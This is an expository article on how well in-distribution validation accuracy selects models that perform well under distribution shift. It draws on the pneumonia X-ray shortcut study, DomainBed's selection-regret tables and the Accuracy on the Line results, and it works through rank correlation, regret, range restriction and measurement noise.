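# How well in-distribution validation accuracy ranks candidate models for out-of-distribution performance

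## Choosing a model without target data, and how to measure the quality of the choice

Model selection in machine learning means choosing one of several trained models. The standard procedure is to hold back part of the training data as a validation set, measure each model's accuracy on it, and keep the model with the highest accuracy. This is sound when the model will be used on the same kind of data. But many classifiers are trained on data from some cameras, years or hospitals and then used on data from others. Whether the procedure still finds a good model then depends on whether the models rank in roughly the same order on the new data as on the validation set.

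A team might have labelled chest X-rays from two hospital systems and want a pneumonia classifier for a third, from which it has no labels. It trains fifty networks, varying the learning rate, architecture and training method, and must choose one to deploy there.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital and tested it on a third system, in Indiana. The network's AUC, the probability that it rates a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing), was 0.931 on held-out images from the first two systems and 0.815 in Indiana. The AUC probably fell because pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia,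 against 1.2% at the NIH. Sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. Networks can recognise the hospital almost perfectly, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but this doesn't help in Indiana. Covid classifiers failed in a similar way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, losing half their predictive performance at new hospitals.

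A shift can make the target much harder, but it harms model selection only if it changes which model is best, as Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. If all fifty networks had the same twelve-point drop at the third hospital, their order would stay the same and the validation set would still identify the best one.

A second experiment by Zech and colleagues is relevant to how models rank. They built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every cohort, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

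| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The two columns rank the networks in exactly opposite order, a plausible example of how the standard rule could pick the worst network. The team's situation is slightly different, because each network here had different training data. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals around its AUCs are wide and overlap.

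### Terms

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. When the training data come from several sources, or domains (here, two hospitals), ID accuracy is measured on the pooled held-out data from all of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the target data, whose distribution differs from that of the training data. In some benchmarks, the target is a subgroup of familiar data instead of a new source. The relevant measure is then worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst.

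The candidates can come from different training methods. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is standard training: it looks for the model f with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. A domain generalization method uses several training domains to do better on an unseen one, often by adding a penalty to the ERM loss. The penalty might, for instance, push the network towards internal features whose mean and covariance match across hospitals.

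Validation selection means choosing the candidate model with the highest ID validation accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed test suite, point out that this rule assumes training and test examples follow similar distributions. They argue that every selection rule needs some assumption of this sort, because choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, says most studies in that field still use validation selection.

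Oracle selection means choosing a model with labelled target data. A team without such data can't do this, so oracle results serve only as a reference for what was attainable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, and only on the final checkpoint. With unlimited access, one could simply train on the target data. Because the cap limits how many settings the search covers, oracle results can be too low as well as too high.

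The hospital token is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but not, or in the opposite direction, in the target data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two ways in which features that don't determine the label can change between training and target. Write p for the training distribution, q for the target distribution, z for such a feature and y for the label. Then

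diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that do not occur in both distributions;

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that hardly ever occur from counting for much.

Suppose half the images in both the training and target data have a token in the corner. In training, 90% of images with the token and 10% of those without it are pneumonia cases; in the target data, the two percentages are swapped. Because z has only two values, the integral is a sum of two terms, each equal to √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Half their sum gives a correlation shift of 0.8, and the diversity shift is 0. If instead every target image has a drawing style that is absent from the training data, the diversity shift is 1. The image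 dataset PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, has mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, where handwritten digits are red or green and the link between colour and label flips in the test data, has mostly correlation shift. Correlation shift looks more dangerous for model selection, since a model can gain ID accuracy by relying on a feature whose link to the label changes in the target data.

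### Measuring agreement and loss

How well the ranking of models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy holds out of distribution (OOD) varies widely. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites earlier work in which ID and OOD accuracy were almost perfectly linearly related, and other work in which they were unrelated or negatively related. *Neural Coherence* (2025), which compared models trained on different mixtures of five datasets, concludes that it is impossible to know beforehand whether validation accuracy will track target accuracy. The experiments use several measures of agreement, which can give quite different impressions of the same pool of models.

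| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID rank | OOD rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 91 | 65 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 92 | 70 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 93 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 94 | 68 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7.

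It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). A clearly negative value means an inverse trend, in which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. In the example, 0.7 looks fairly high.

Kendall's τ compares how the two accuracies order each pair of models. Eight of the ten pairs have the same order on both accuracies and two have opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both discordant pairs involve E, the model that validation selection picks, but a swap at the top lowers plain τ by only as much as a swap between the two worst models.

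A weighted form of τ addresses this. Vigna (2014) proposed it in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* after noticing that different importance scores for Wikipedia pages had nearly identical top lists but a low τ, because noise among millions of obscure pages outweighed the agreement at the top. His index gives each pair the weight 1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1), where r and s are the two items' ranks, counted from zero at the top. By default, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates the index once with the ranks from each ordering and averages the results. For the five models, the total weight is 9.13. With ID ranks the discordant pairs weigh 2.83, which gives (9.13 − 2 × 2.83)/9.13 = 0.38; with OOD ranks they weigh 2.17, which gives 0.53. The average is 0.45, well below 0.7. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, use this index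 alongside Spearman's when ranking candidate models because they consider it suited to finding the best item.

Pearson's r, the covariance of the two accuracies divided by the product of their standard deviations, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variance in one accuracy that a linear fit on the other explains. Accuracies are bounded at 0 and 100%, so a straight line can hold only over part of the range. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) therefore first apply the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near both bounds. On the probit scale, the step from 90% to 94% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%. They found that on this scale many models lie close to one rising line for a range of datasets. The five models here have r = 0.69 and R² = 0.47.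 The transform preserves order, so it does not change the Spearman and Kendall correlations.

R² can also mislead, because it has no sign and a few outliers can inflate it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested scores that predict OOD accuracy without labels, shows both problems in real data. One score had an R² of 0.912 with true accuracy but a Spearman coefficient of only 0.475, because a handful of very bad models inflated the R². Another had an R² of 0.881 but a Spearman coefficient of −0.911, because higher scores went with lower accuracy.

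Rank correlations also depend on which models are in the pool. Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 network configurations at a time on molecular, protein and drug-response tasks and computed the Spearman correlation between validation loss and deployment loss. It was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, 0.19 for unseen drugs, and near zero on two protein tasks. On one of the protein tasks, the correlation rose from −0.75 to near zero when they removed networks that had effectively stopped working. Those networks gave almost constant output, which scored badly on validation but happened to score well on deployment.

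All of these measures ignore the thing the team at the third hospital cares about, which is how much accuracy it gave up. Selection regret measures that directly:

regret = OOD accuracy of the best candidate in the pool − OOD accuracy of the candidate chosen.

In the example, the regret is 75 − 68 = 7 points. The average OOD accuracy of the pool is 67.6, so choosing a model at random would have an expected regret of 7.4 points. With a Spearman coefficient of 0.7, validation selection has a regret 0.4 points lower than that.

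Regret can also be small when the rank correlation is poor. If the five models had OOD accuracies of 70.4, 70.3, 70.2, 70.1 and 70.0, the Spearman coefficient could be −1 with a regret of only 0.4 points, which few teams would notice. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the validation-best setting in five of six hyperparameter searches was not the best on at least one OOD test set, but the searches did not establish a measurable penalty for choosing by validation. By contrast, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests models on combinations of attributes missing from the training data, reports that ID validation was usually the better of the selection metrics tested but still fell short of the oracle by 9.26% on average.

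Regret also has weaknesses. It is zero when every candidate in the pool is equally bad. It depends on only one or two models, so it varies a lot between repetitions. It also tends to be too high when the same finite test set is used both to identify the best candidate and to score it, because the candidate with the highest measured accuracy has usually benefited from noise. It is therefore sensible to report regret with a rank correlation and the spread of OOD accuracies in the pool.

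### Narrow pools

A correlation between ID and OOD accuracy describes a pool of models as much as it describes a pair of datasets. Suppose OOD accuracy rises one point for every point of ID accuracy, with a random scatter around that line of 2 points (standard deviation). If ID accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of σ, then

r = σ / √(σ² + 2²).

With the same line and the same scatter, the correlation is r = 4/√20 = 0.89 in a wide pool (σ = 4) but only r = 1/√5 = 0.45 in a pool of well-tuned models (σ = 1).

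Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is an old problem in personnel testing. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that test scores vary less among the people hired than among all applicants, so the correlation within the hired group understates the test's validity. The smaller the hired group's standard deviation is relative to the applicants', the greater the understatement. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people admitted.

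Yu and colleagues found that, on the image dataset NICO++, one of their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 with true accuracy over all models but 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. The correlation can also be higher among the top models. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier models got wrong, another score's correlation rose from 0.417 overall to 0.927 in its top tenth, because most of the models there were poor and in no clear order, while the few good ones stood out.

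It would be a mistake to write off the weak correlation in a narrow pool as a statistical artefact. If ID and OOD accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the expected regret is

(1 − r) × (standard deviation of OOD accuracy) × m,

where m is the expected height of the best of n draws above the mean, in standard deviations. For 20 candidates m is about 1.87. The wide pool above then has an expected regret of 0.11 × 4.47 × 1.87 ≈ 0.9 points, and the narrow pool 0.55 × 2.24 × 1.87 ≈ 2.3 points. The team with the well-tuned models really does choose worse relative to what it has, since its candidates barely differ in the one thing it can measure and still differ by a couple of points in the thing it can't. In the extreme case many models fit the training distribution equally well and part ways only on shifted data, a situation known as underspecification.

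Selection by validation accuracy should be judged on the models someone would actually choose from. A correlation of 0.89 across models ranging from toy to state-of-the-art is good evidence that validation accuracy can rule out bad models, but weak evidence that it can distinguish among the good ones.

### Noise in the validation score

So far the ID accuracies have been exact. In reality they are estimates from a finite number of images. For a model with true accuracy a, tested on n images, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 95% accuracy and 2,000 images that is

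√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2000) = 0.0049,

or about 0.5 points. Now suppose the true ID accuracies in the pool also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is realistic for tuned candidates. The measured accuracies then have a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, of which only half reflects real differences between models. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation by the square root of that share (the statistical term is attenuation). A true correlation of 0.9 appears as

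0.9 × √(0.25/0.50) = 0.9 × 0.71 ≈ 0.64.

Noise in the OOD score lowers the correlation further, by the same formula. If the target test set also has 2,000 images and accuracies on it are around 70%, the standard error is about 1 point. With a true standard deviation of 2 points in those accuracies, the correlation falls from 0.64 to roughly 0.57. The arithmetic is for Pearson's r, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.

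This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic for the usual case because it treats the models' errors as independent. Normally all candidates are scored on the same validation images, so an unusually hard sample of images lowers every score and leaves the order alone. Only noise that the models don't share can change the ranking. If the correlation between two models' hits and misses on individual images is 0.5, half the noise variance drops out, and the true 0.9 appears as about 0.74.

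Range restriction makes noise a bigger problem, because the closer the candidates are in accuracy, the larger the share of noise in their measured differences. Of the two, only noise is easy to reduce. With 20,000 validation images instead of 2,000, the standard error falls to 0.15 points and the observed correlation rises from 0.64 to about 0.86. No validation set from the training hospitals, however large, can raise the correlation above 0.9, because the remaining disagreement is a real difference between what makes a model good at those hospitals and what makes it good at the third hospital.

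## DomainBed: what validation selection costs on seven benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare domain generalization methods under equal conditions. They also selected models from the same training runs in more than one way, including with validation data and with target labels, so their tables show how much accuracy is lost by selecting with validation data instead of target labels. The first version of the study, from July 2020, covers nine training methods and 45,900 networks. The version published at the ICLR 2021 conference covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

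### Datasets and protocol

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digits with three different links between colour and label, one of them reversed | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | digits at six angles from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | photographs from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
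| Office-Home | everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wild animals photographed by camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain serves once as the hidden target while the networks train on the other domains of the same dataset, which makes 31 targets. For every method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. For ERM, a setting consists of a learning rate, a batch size, a dropout rate and a weight decay (except on the two MNIST datasets, which have no weight decay setting). The other methods add their own hyperparameters, such as the strength of a penalty. On the five larger-image datasets, every candidate starts from the same ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already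 trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The two MNIST datasets use a small network trained from scratch.

DomainBed randomly splits each domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). The networks train on the large parts of the training domains. Validation selection uses the pooled small parts of those same domains, and oracle selection uses the small part of the target domain. The final score comes from the large part of the target domain, which neither rule uses, so selecting on target images doesn't inflate the oracle score.

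Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, splits and initial weights. Their standard errors therefore include chance variation from the hyperparameter search, which many earlier papers had ignored. Nine methods, 31 targets, 20 settings and three repetitions come to 16,740 networks. Most of the study's other networks were trained for a third selection criterion, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which needs extra networks for every setting.

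### The regret figures

Subtracting the validation-selected score from the oracle score gives an estimate of selection regret. In the first version of the study the figures are:

| Dataset | ERM, validation selection | ERM, oracle selection | ERM regret | Regret across the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 5.9 to 18.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
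| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.8 | 0.4 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 52.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 to 6.3 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Average | 67.0 | 68.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 to 3.2 |

Almost none of the datasets has a regret close to the 1.9-point average. Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita account for 12.0 of the 13.9 points of total ERM regret, and the other five datasets average 0.4. A team whose problem resembled Office-Home or DomainNet would have lost almost no accuracy by selecting models on its validation set, but a team working with camera-trap images would have misclassified about one more image in eighteen.

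Regret also varies a lot between targets within a dataset. For ERM on TerraIncognita it was 9.1 points at one camera location, 6.2 and 5.7 at two others, and 1.0 at the fourth. On PACS it was 4.9 points when cartoons were the target, 1.3 for sketches, and slightly below zero for photographs and paintings.

TerraIncognita is the more worrying of the two datasets with large regret, because nobody designed it to defeat validation. Backgrounds are a likely cause. A camera trap photographs the same scene repeatedly, so a network can gain validation accuracy by learning which animals usually appear at each location. Results on the dataset also fluctuate so much that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) left it out of its comparison. But noise alone can't explain the regret, which is positive for all nine methods in the first version and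 for all fourteen in the ICLR 2021 version, where it ranges from 2.9 to 9.8 points.

The ICLR 2021 version otherwise gives similar results for ERM. Average accuracy is 66.6 with validation selection and 68.7 with oracle selection, a regret of 2.1 (the paper's text gives 2.3). Switching from validation to oracle selection raises accuracy from 46.1 to 53.0 on TerraIncognita and from 85.5 to 86.7 on PACS, but lowers it from 66.5 to 66.4 on Office-Home.

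### A good candidate that validation rejects

The largest regret in the first version belongs to invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST. IRM looks for internal features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. In practice, as *Moment Alignment* (2025) sets out, it minimizes

ERM loss + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖∇ℒₖ(w)‖²,

where K is the number of training domains, ℒₖ is the loss in domain k and w is the final classifier, so the penalty is large if some domain's loss would fall quickly with a small change to w.

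Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew λ from between 0.1 and 100,000, so the 20 IRM candidates for each target could differ far more than 20 ERM candidates. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8 with validation selection, about the same as every other method, and 70.2 with oracle selection. The whole difference comes from the domain with the reversed colour link, where IRM scored 10.1 with validation selection and 65.2 with oracle selection. Chance is 50 with two classes, so validation selection chose a model far worse than chance even though the search had produced one that was clearly better.

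ERM's regret on the same target was 20.0 points (from 10.0 to 30.0), much less than IRM's 55.1. It was smaller because even the oracle's choice among the ERM candidates was less accurate than random guessing, not because validation accuracy was better at selecting a model.

Colored MNIST alone is enough to change the ranking of the methods. By average score, IRM came eighth of nine with validation selection and second with the oracle, while ERM fell from third to sixth. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would beat IRM by 1.8 points even under oracle selection. Validation selection therefore concealed IRM's large advantage on one kind of shift, not a general advantage.

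The study's best-known conclusion is that no method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection criteria, partly because many methods have settings that make them behave like ERM. In the first version, the best average with validation selection was 67.2, only 0.2 points above ERM. It came from CORAL, a method that matches the mean and covariance of features across domains. Using the oracle to select among the ERM candidates would have raised ERM's average by 1.9 points, but the oracle requires target labels.

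### How regret can come out negative

The best candidate in a pool is at least as good as the one chosen, so true regret can't be negative, but DomainBed's estimates of it can be, for two reasons.

The first is that the two rules choose from different sets of candidates. Oracle selection is limited to the final checkpoint of each run, while validation selection can also choose an earlier one. If a network gets worse on the target late in training, validation selection may choose a better checkpoint that was unavailable to oracle selection. This may partly explain IRM's result on DomainNet in the ICLR 2021 version, where the oracle score was 28.0 and the validation-selected score was 33.9, an apparent regret of −5.9. Those scores have standard errors of 5.1 and 2.8, however, so the difference may be mostly due to chance.

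The second reason is noise in the oracle's own choice. An average Office-Home domain has about 3,900 images, and the oracle sees a fifth of them, roughly 780. At 67% accuracy the standard error is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 780) = 0.017,

or 1.7 points. If the leading candidates differ by less than a point on the target, the oracle is close to picking among them at random, even allowing for the fact that they are all scored on the same images. Validation selection has three domains' worth of images to work with, about 2,300. ERM's regret of −0.4 on Office-Home is well within this noise, since both scores have a standard error of 0.5.

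Both problems make DomainBed understate the true regret on average, because the oracle's choice can fall short of the best candidate but can't exceed it. Office-Home's true regret is probably a little above zero, and TerraIncognita's is probably more than 5.5.

### What the tables leave open

DomainBed measures the regret of the chosen model but can't show how well validation accuracy ranks the whole pool. Its tables report only the target accuracies of the models that the three selection criteria picked from each pool of 20, and they give no validation accuracies. Near-zero regret on Office-Home could mean that validation accuracy ranked all 20 candidates correctly, or only that the candidates were so similar that any choice would have scored about as well. On Rotated MNIST, where all the reported scores are about 98%, the second explanation is almost certainly right. To tell the two explanations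 apart, we would need at least the average target accuracy of each pool.

The tables also provide little evidence about choosing between methods, because each search covers only one method. A team with fifty assorted networks would compare validation accuracies across all of them.

In the ICLR 2021 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran a larger ERM search on PACS, with 100 settings instead of 20, and report that the extra trials didn't improve results significantly. That is true of validation selection, which went from 85.5 to 85.2, but the oracle score rose from 86.7 to 88.0, so regret grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. If validation accuracy ranked the candidates well, a search five times as large should have helped both rules. Instead, the larger search seems to have added better models that validation selection didn't pick. This is one dataset with three repetitions, but it tentatively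 suggests that regret figures from 20 draws are too low for teams that run larger searches.

In the same version, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's target accuracy by an average of 5.3 points on the five datasets that use these networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that gains in OOD accuracy come largely from gains in ID accuracy. They also conjecture that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, target accuracy depends mainly on their original ImageNet accuracy. If so, ID accuracy could be a good guide for choosing an architecture even if it is a poor one for choosing a learning rate.

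Validation selection beat the leave-one-out criterion on several datasets, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that this does not make it the right way to tune hyperparameters. No method clearly outperformed ERM under validation selection, and the oracle's lead of about two points suggests there is room for a better selection rule. They recommend that anyone who proposes a domain generalization method also say how to choose its hyperparameters, and they regard a method without such a rule as incomplete.

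### Later measurements

The 2020 figures depend on the networks and searches of the time, but a later study with a different design also found low regret on DomainNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained on three of its domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. Regret was 0.07 points one way and 0.82 the other. On NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds, it was 0.49 and 1.26. These numbers are if anything too high, because the oracle took the best test score. When one model had to be used for three target domains at once, the NICO++ figures fell from 0.49 to 0.10 and from 1.26 to 0.72, because a setting that happens to suit one target often doesn't suit the next.

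Absolute scores vary much more between set-ups than between selection rules. *Moment Alignment* fine-tuned a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with ERM and oracle selection. The model scored 80.2 on PACS and 36.5 on TerraIncognita, well below the 85.7 and 47.2 that the 2020 ResNet-50 reached with validation selection. An oracle score from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a validation-selected score from another.

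The same problem arises when choosing a checkpoint within a single run. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy to the one with the best target accuracy (the oracle). Validation selection captured about 53% of the gain available to the oracle in one setting and 26% in another. One network scored 1.03 points below ERM under validation selection but 2.80 points above it under oracle selection.

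Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied 540 runs on PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, each with 51 checkpoints. On average, about four checkpoints per run came within half a point of the best validation accuracy. The researchers chose among these by how well the predicted probabilities fitted the validation data, which requires no target labels. On Office-Home and TerraIncognita, average target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But in 14% of all 540 runs the new choice lowered target accuracy by at least one point, and in 5% by three or more, even though it lowered validation accuracy by at most half a point.

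The oracle's lead shows that the pool contains better models, but finding them without target labels is hard. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) develops a selection rule using VLCS and Office-Home. The rule shortlists 16 of 64 settings by pooled validation accuracy, then favors those that perform well and evenly across source domains held out of training. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a set of synthetic images of car interiors. Compared with plain validation selection, it gained 0.44 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO. The average gain was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. The rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 on one car model.

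## Thousands of models near one line: the Accuracy on the Line study

DomainBed's tables give the target accuracy of the chosen models but not the ranking of the rest of the pool. Miller and colleagues provide that ranking for a different set of shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on ID and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Including checkpoints saved during training, they made about 100,000 evaluations. The models include nearest neighbours, random forests, logistic regression, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

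On most of the shifts, models of every type lie close to one rising line on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made by the same recipe | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
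| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made by the same recipe | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 62 kinds of land use) | later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (camera traps, 182 classes), pretrained models | cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The line is usually not the diagonal on which both accuracies would be equal. A standard ResNet loses 8 to 9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, yet the models rank in almost the same order on both. Older theory did not predict this, because it only bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, so a model could fall anywhere in a band around the diagonal.

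### What moves a model along the line

DomainBed left open whether ID accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a learning rate. Miller and colleagues tested hyperparameters directly, with ridge regression, a linear classifier on random image features, and ResNets. For the ResNets they varied the depth from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10 and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 100,000. They also evaluated every network after each of its 350 passes through the data, and retrained the models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

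Each of these changes nearly always moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line (R² = 0.99). The same happened on CINIC-10 and on the foggy images. On FMoW, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region. On these shifts, then, changes such as a better learning rate or more data of the same kind raise OOD accuracy only by about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts.

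A learning rate of 10 or a weight decay of 100,000 will ruin most networks, so these pools contain many models that nobody would deploy. Including them widens the range of accuracies, which raises R².

### Where the line blurs

Isotropic Gaussian noise, one of the simplest artificial corruptions applied to CIFAR-10, gave one of the worst fits, with an R² of only 0.44. This noise has the same strength in every direction of pixel space. When Miller and colleagues gave it the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that it varied most in the directions where the images vary most, R² rose to 0.93. They also found no precise line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

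The low figure for iWildCam models trained from scratch is harder to interpret, because some of the scatter is probably measurement noise. These models are scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species. A species with a thousand test images therefore counts no more than one with ten. Many species are that rare, and the error bars are wide.

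An earlier version of iWildCam shows how much depends on the way a team splits off its validation data. It randomly divided images from the training cameras between the training and ID test sets. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so near-identical frames of the same animal could end up in both sets. The current version splits the images by date. With the random split, the correlation was far weaker, and the fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical line because almost all had high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely. The OOD test was set up the same way in both versions. Miller and colleagues changed a few training settings between the two experiments, but they are confident that the split is the main cause. A hospital team that puts two X-rays of the same patient on opposite sides of its split may have the same problem.

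### Pretraining and second lines

Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the ID data. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, these networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line. On iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet's photographs, which are taken from many viewpoints, makes a network more robust to new camera angles. This would help little with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

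Among the fine-tuned iWildCam networks, those with some weight decay seem to lie above the line of those with none, meaning they score higher OOD at the same ID score. Selecting by ID validation score would miss this advantage. It would have done little harm in this pool, though, since the best models on both measures used no weight decay.

Networks that never trained on the ID data differ more. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks directly to CIFAR-10 by matching up the classes. These networks lay on a separate line closer to the diagonal, so they lost less accuracy under the shift. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, was also above the main line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had already linked such outliers to training data. It reports that, among accurate ImageNet models, the main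 ones above the line had trained on much more data than the rest, although not every model with more data was above it.

A model's position relative to the line also depends on the validation set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy than the line for ImageNet models predicts from their ImageNet accuracy. When accuracy on held-out YFCC images was the predictor instead, the ImageNet models looked better than expected. A team that compares downloaded models with its own would be validating them all on data that only its own models were trained for, so selecting by validation accuracy would tend to underrate the downloaded models and favour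 the team's own.

### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in a simple artificial setting. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the two classes are round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The shift changes the centre and the width:

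μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the original signal, γ rescales the noise, and β is the length of a step in a new direction Δ, a random vector of length 1. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracies are

ID accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) )

OOD accuracy = Φ( (α/γ) · θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖ ).

The probit transform removes Φ from both. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ, plus a term that depends on how far the weights point along Δ. The theorem bounds this term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

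| Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The bound shrinks as d grows because, in many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The product θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions.

This argument fails if Δ depends on θ. If the shift points directly against a classifier's weights, the product is −1, however large d is. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, Miller and colleagues broke the trend by aiming a Δ of length only 0.03, instead of 1, against one of the classifiers.

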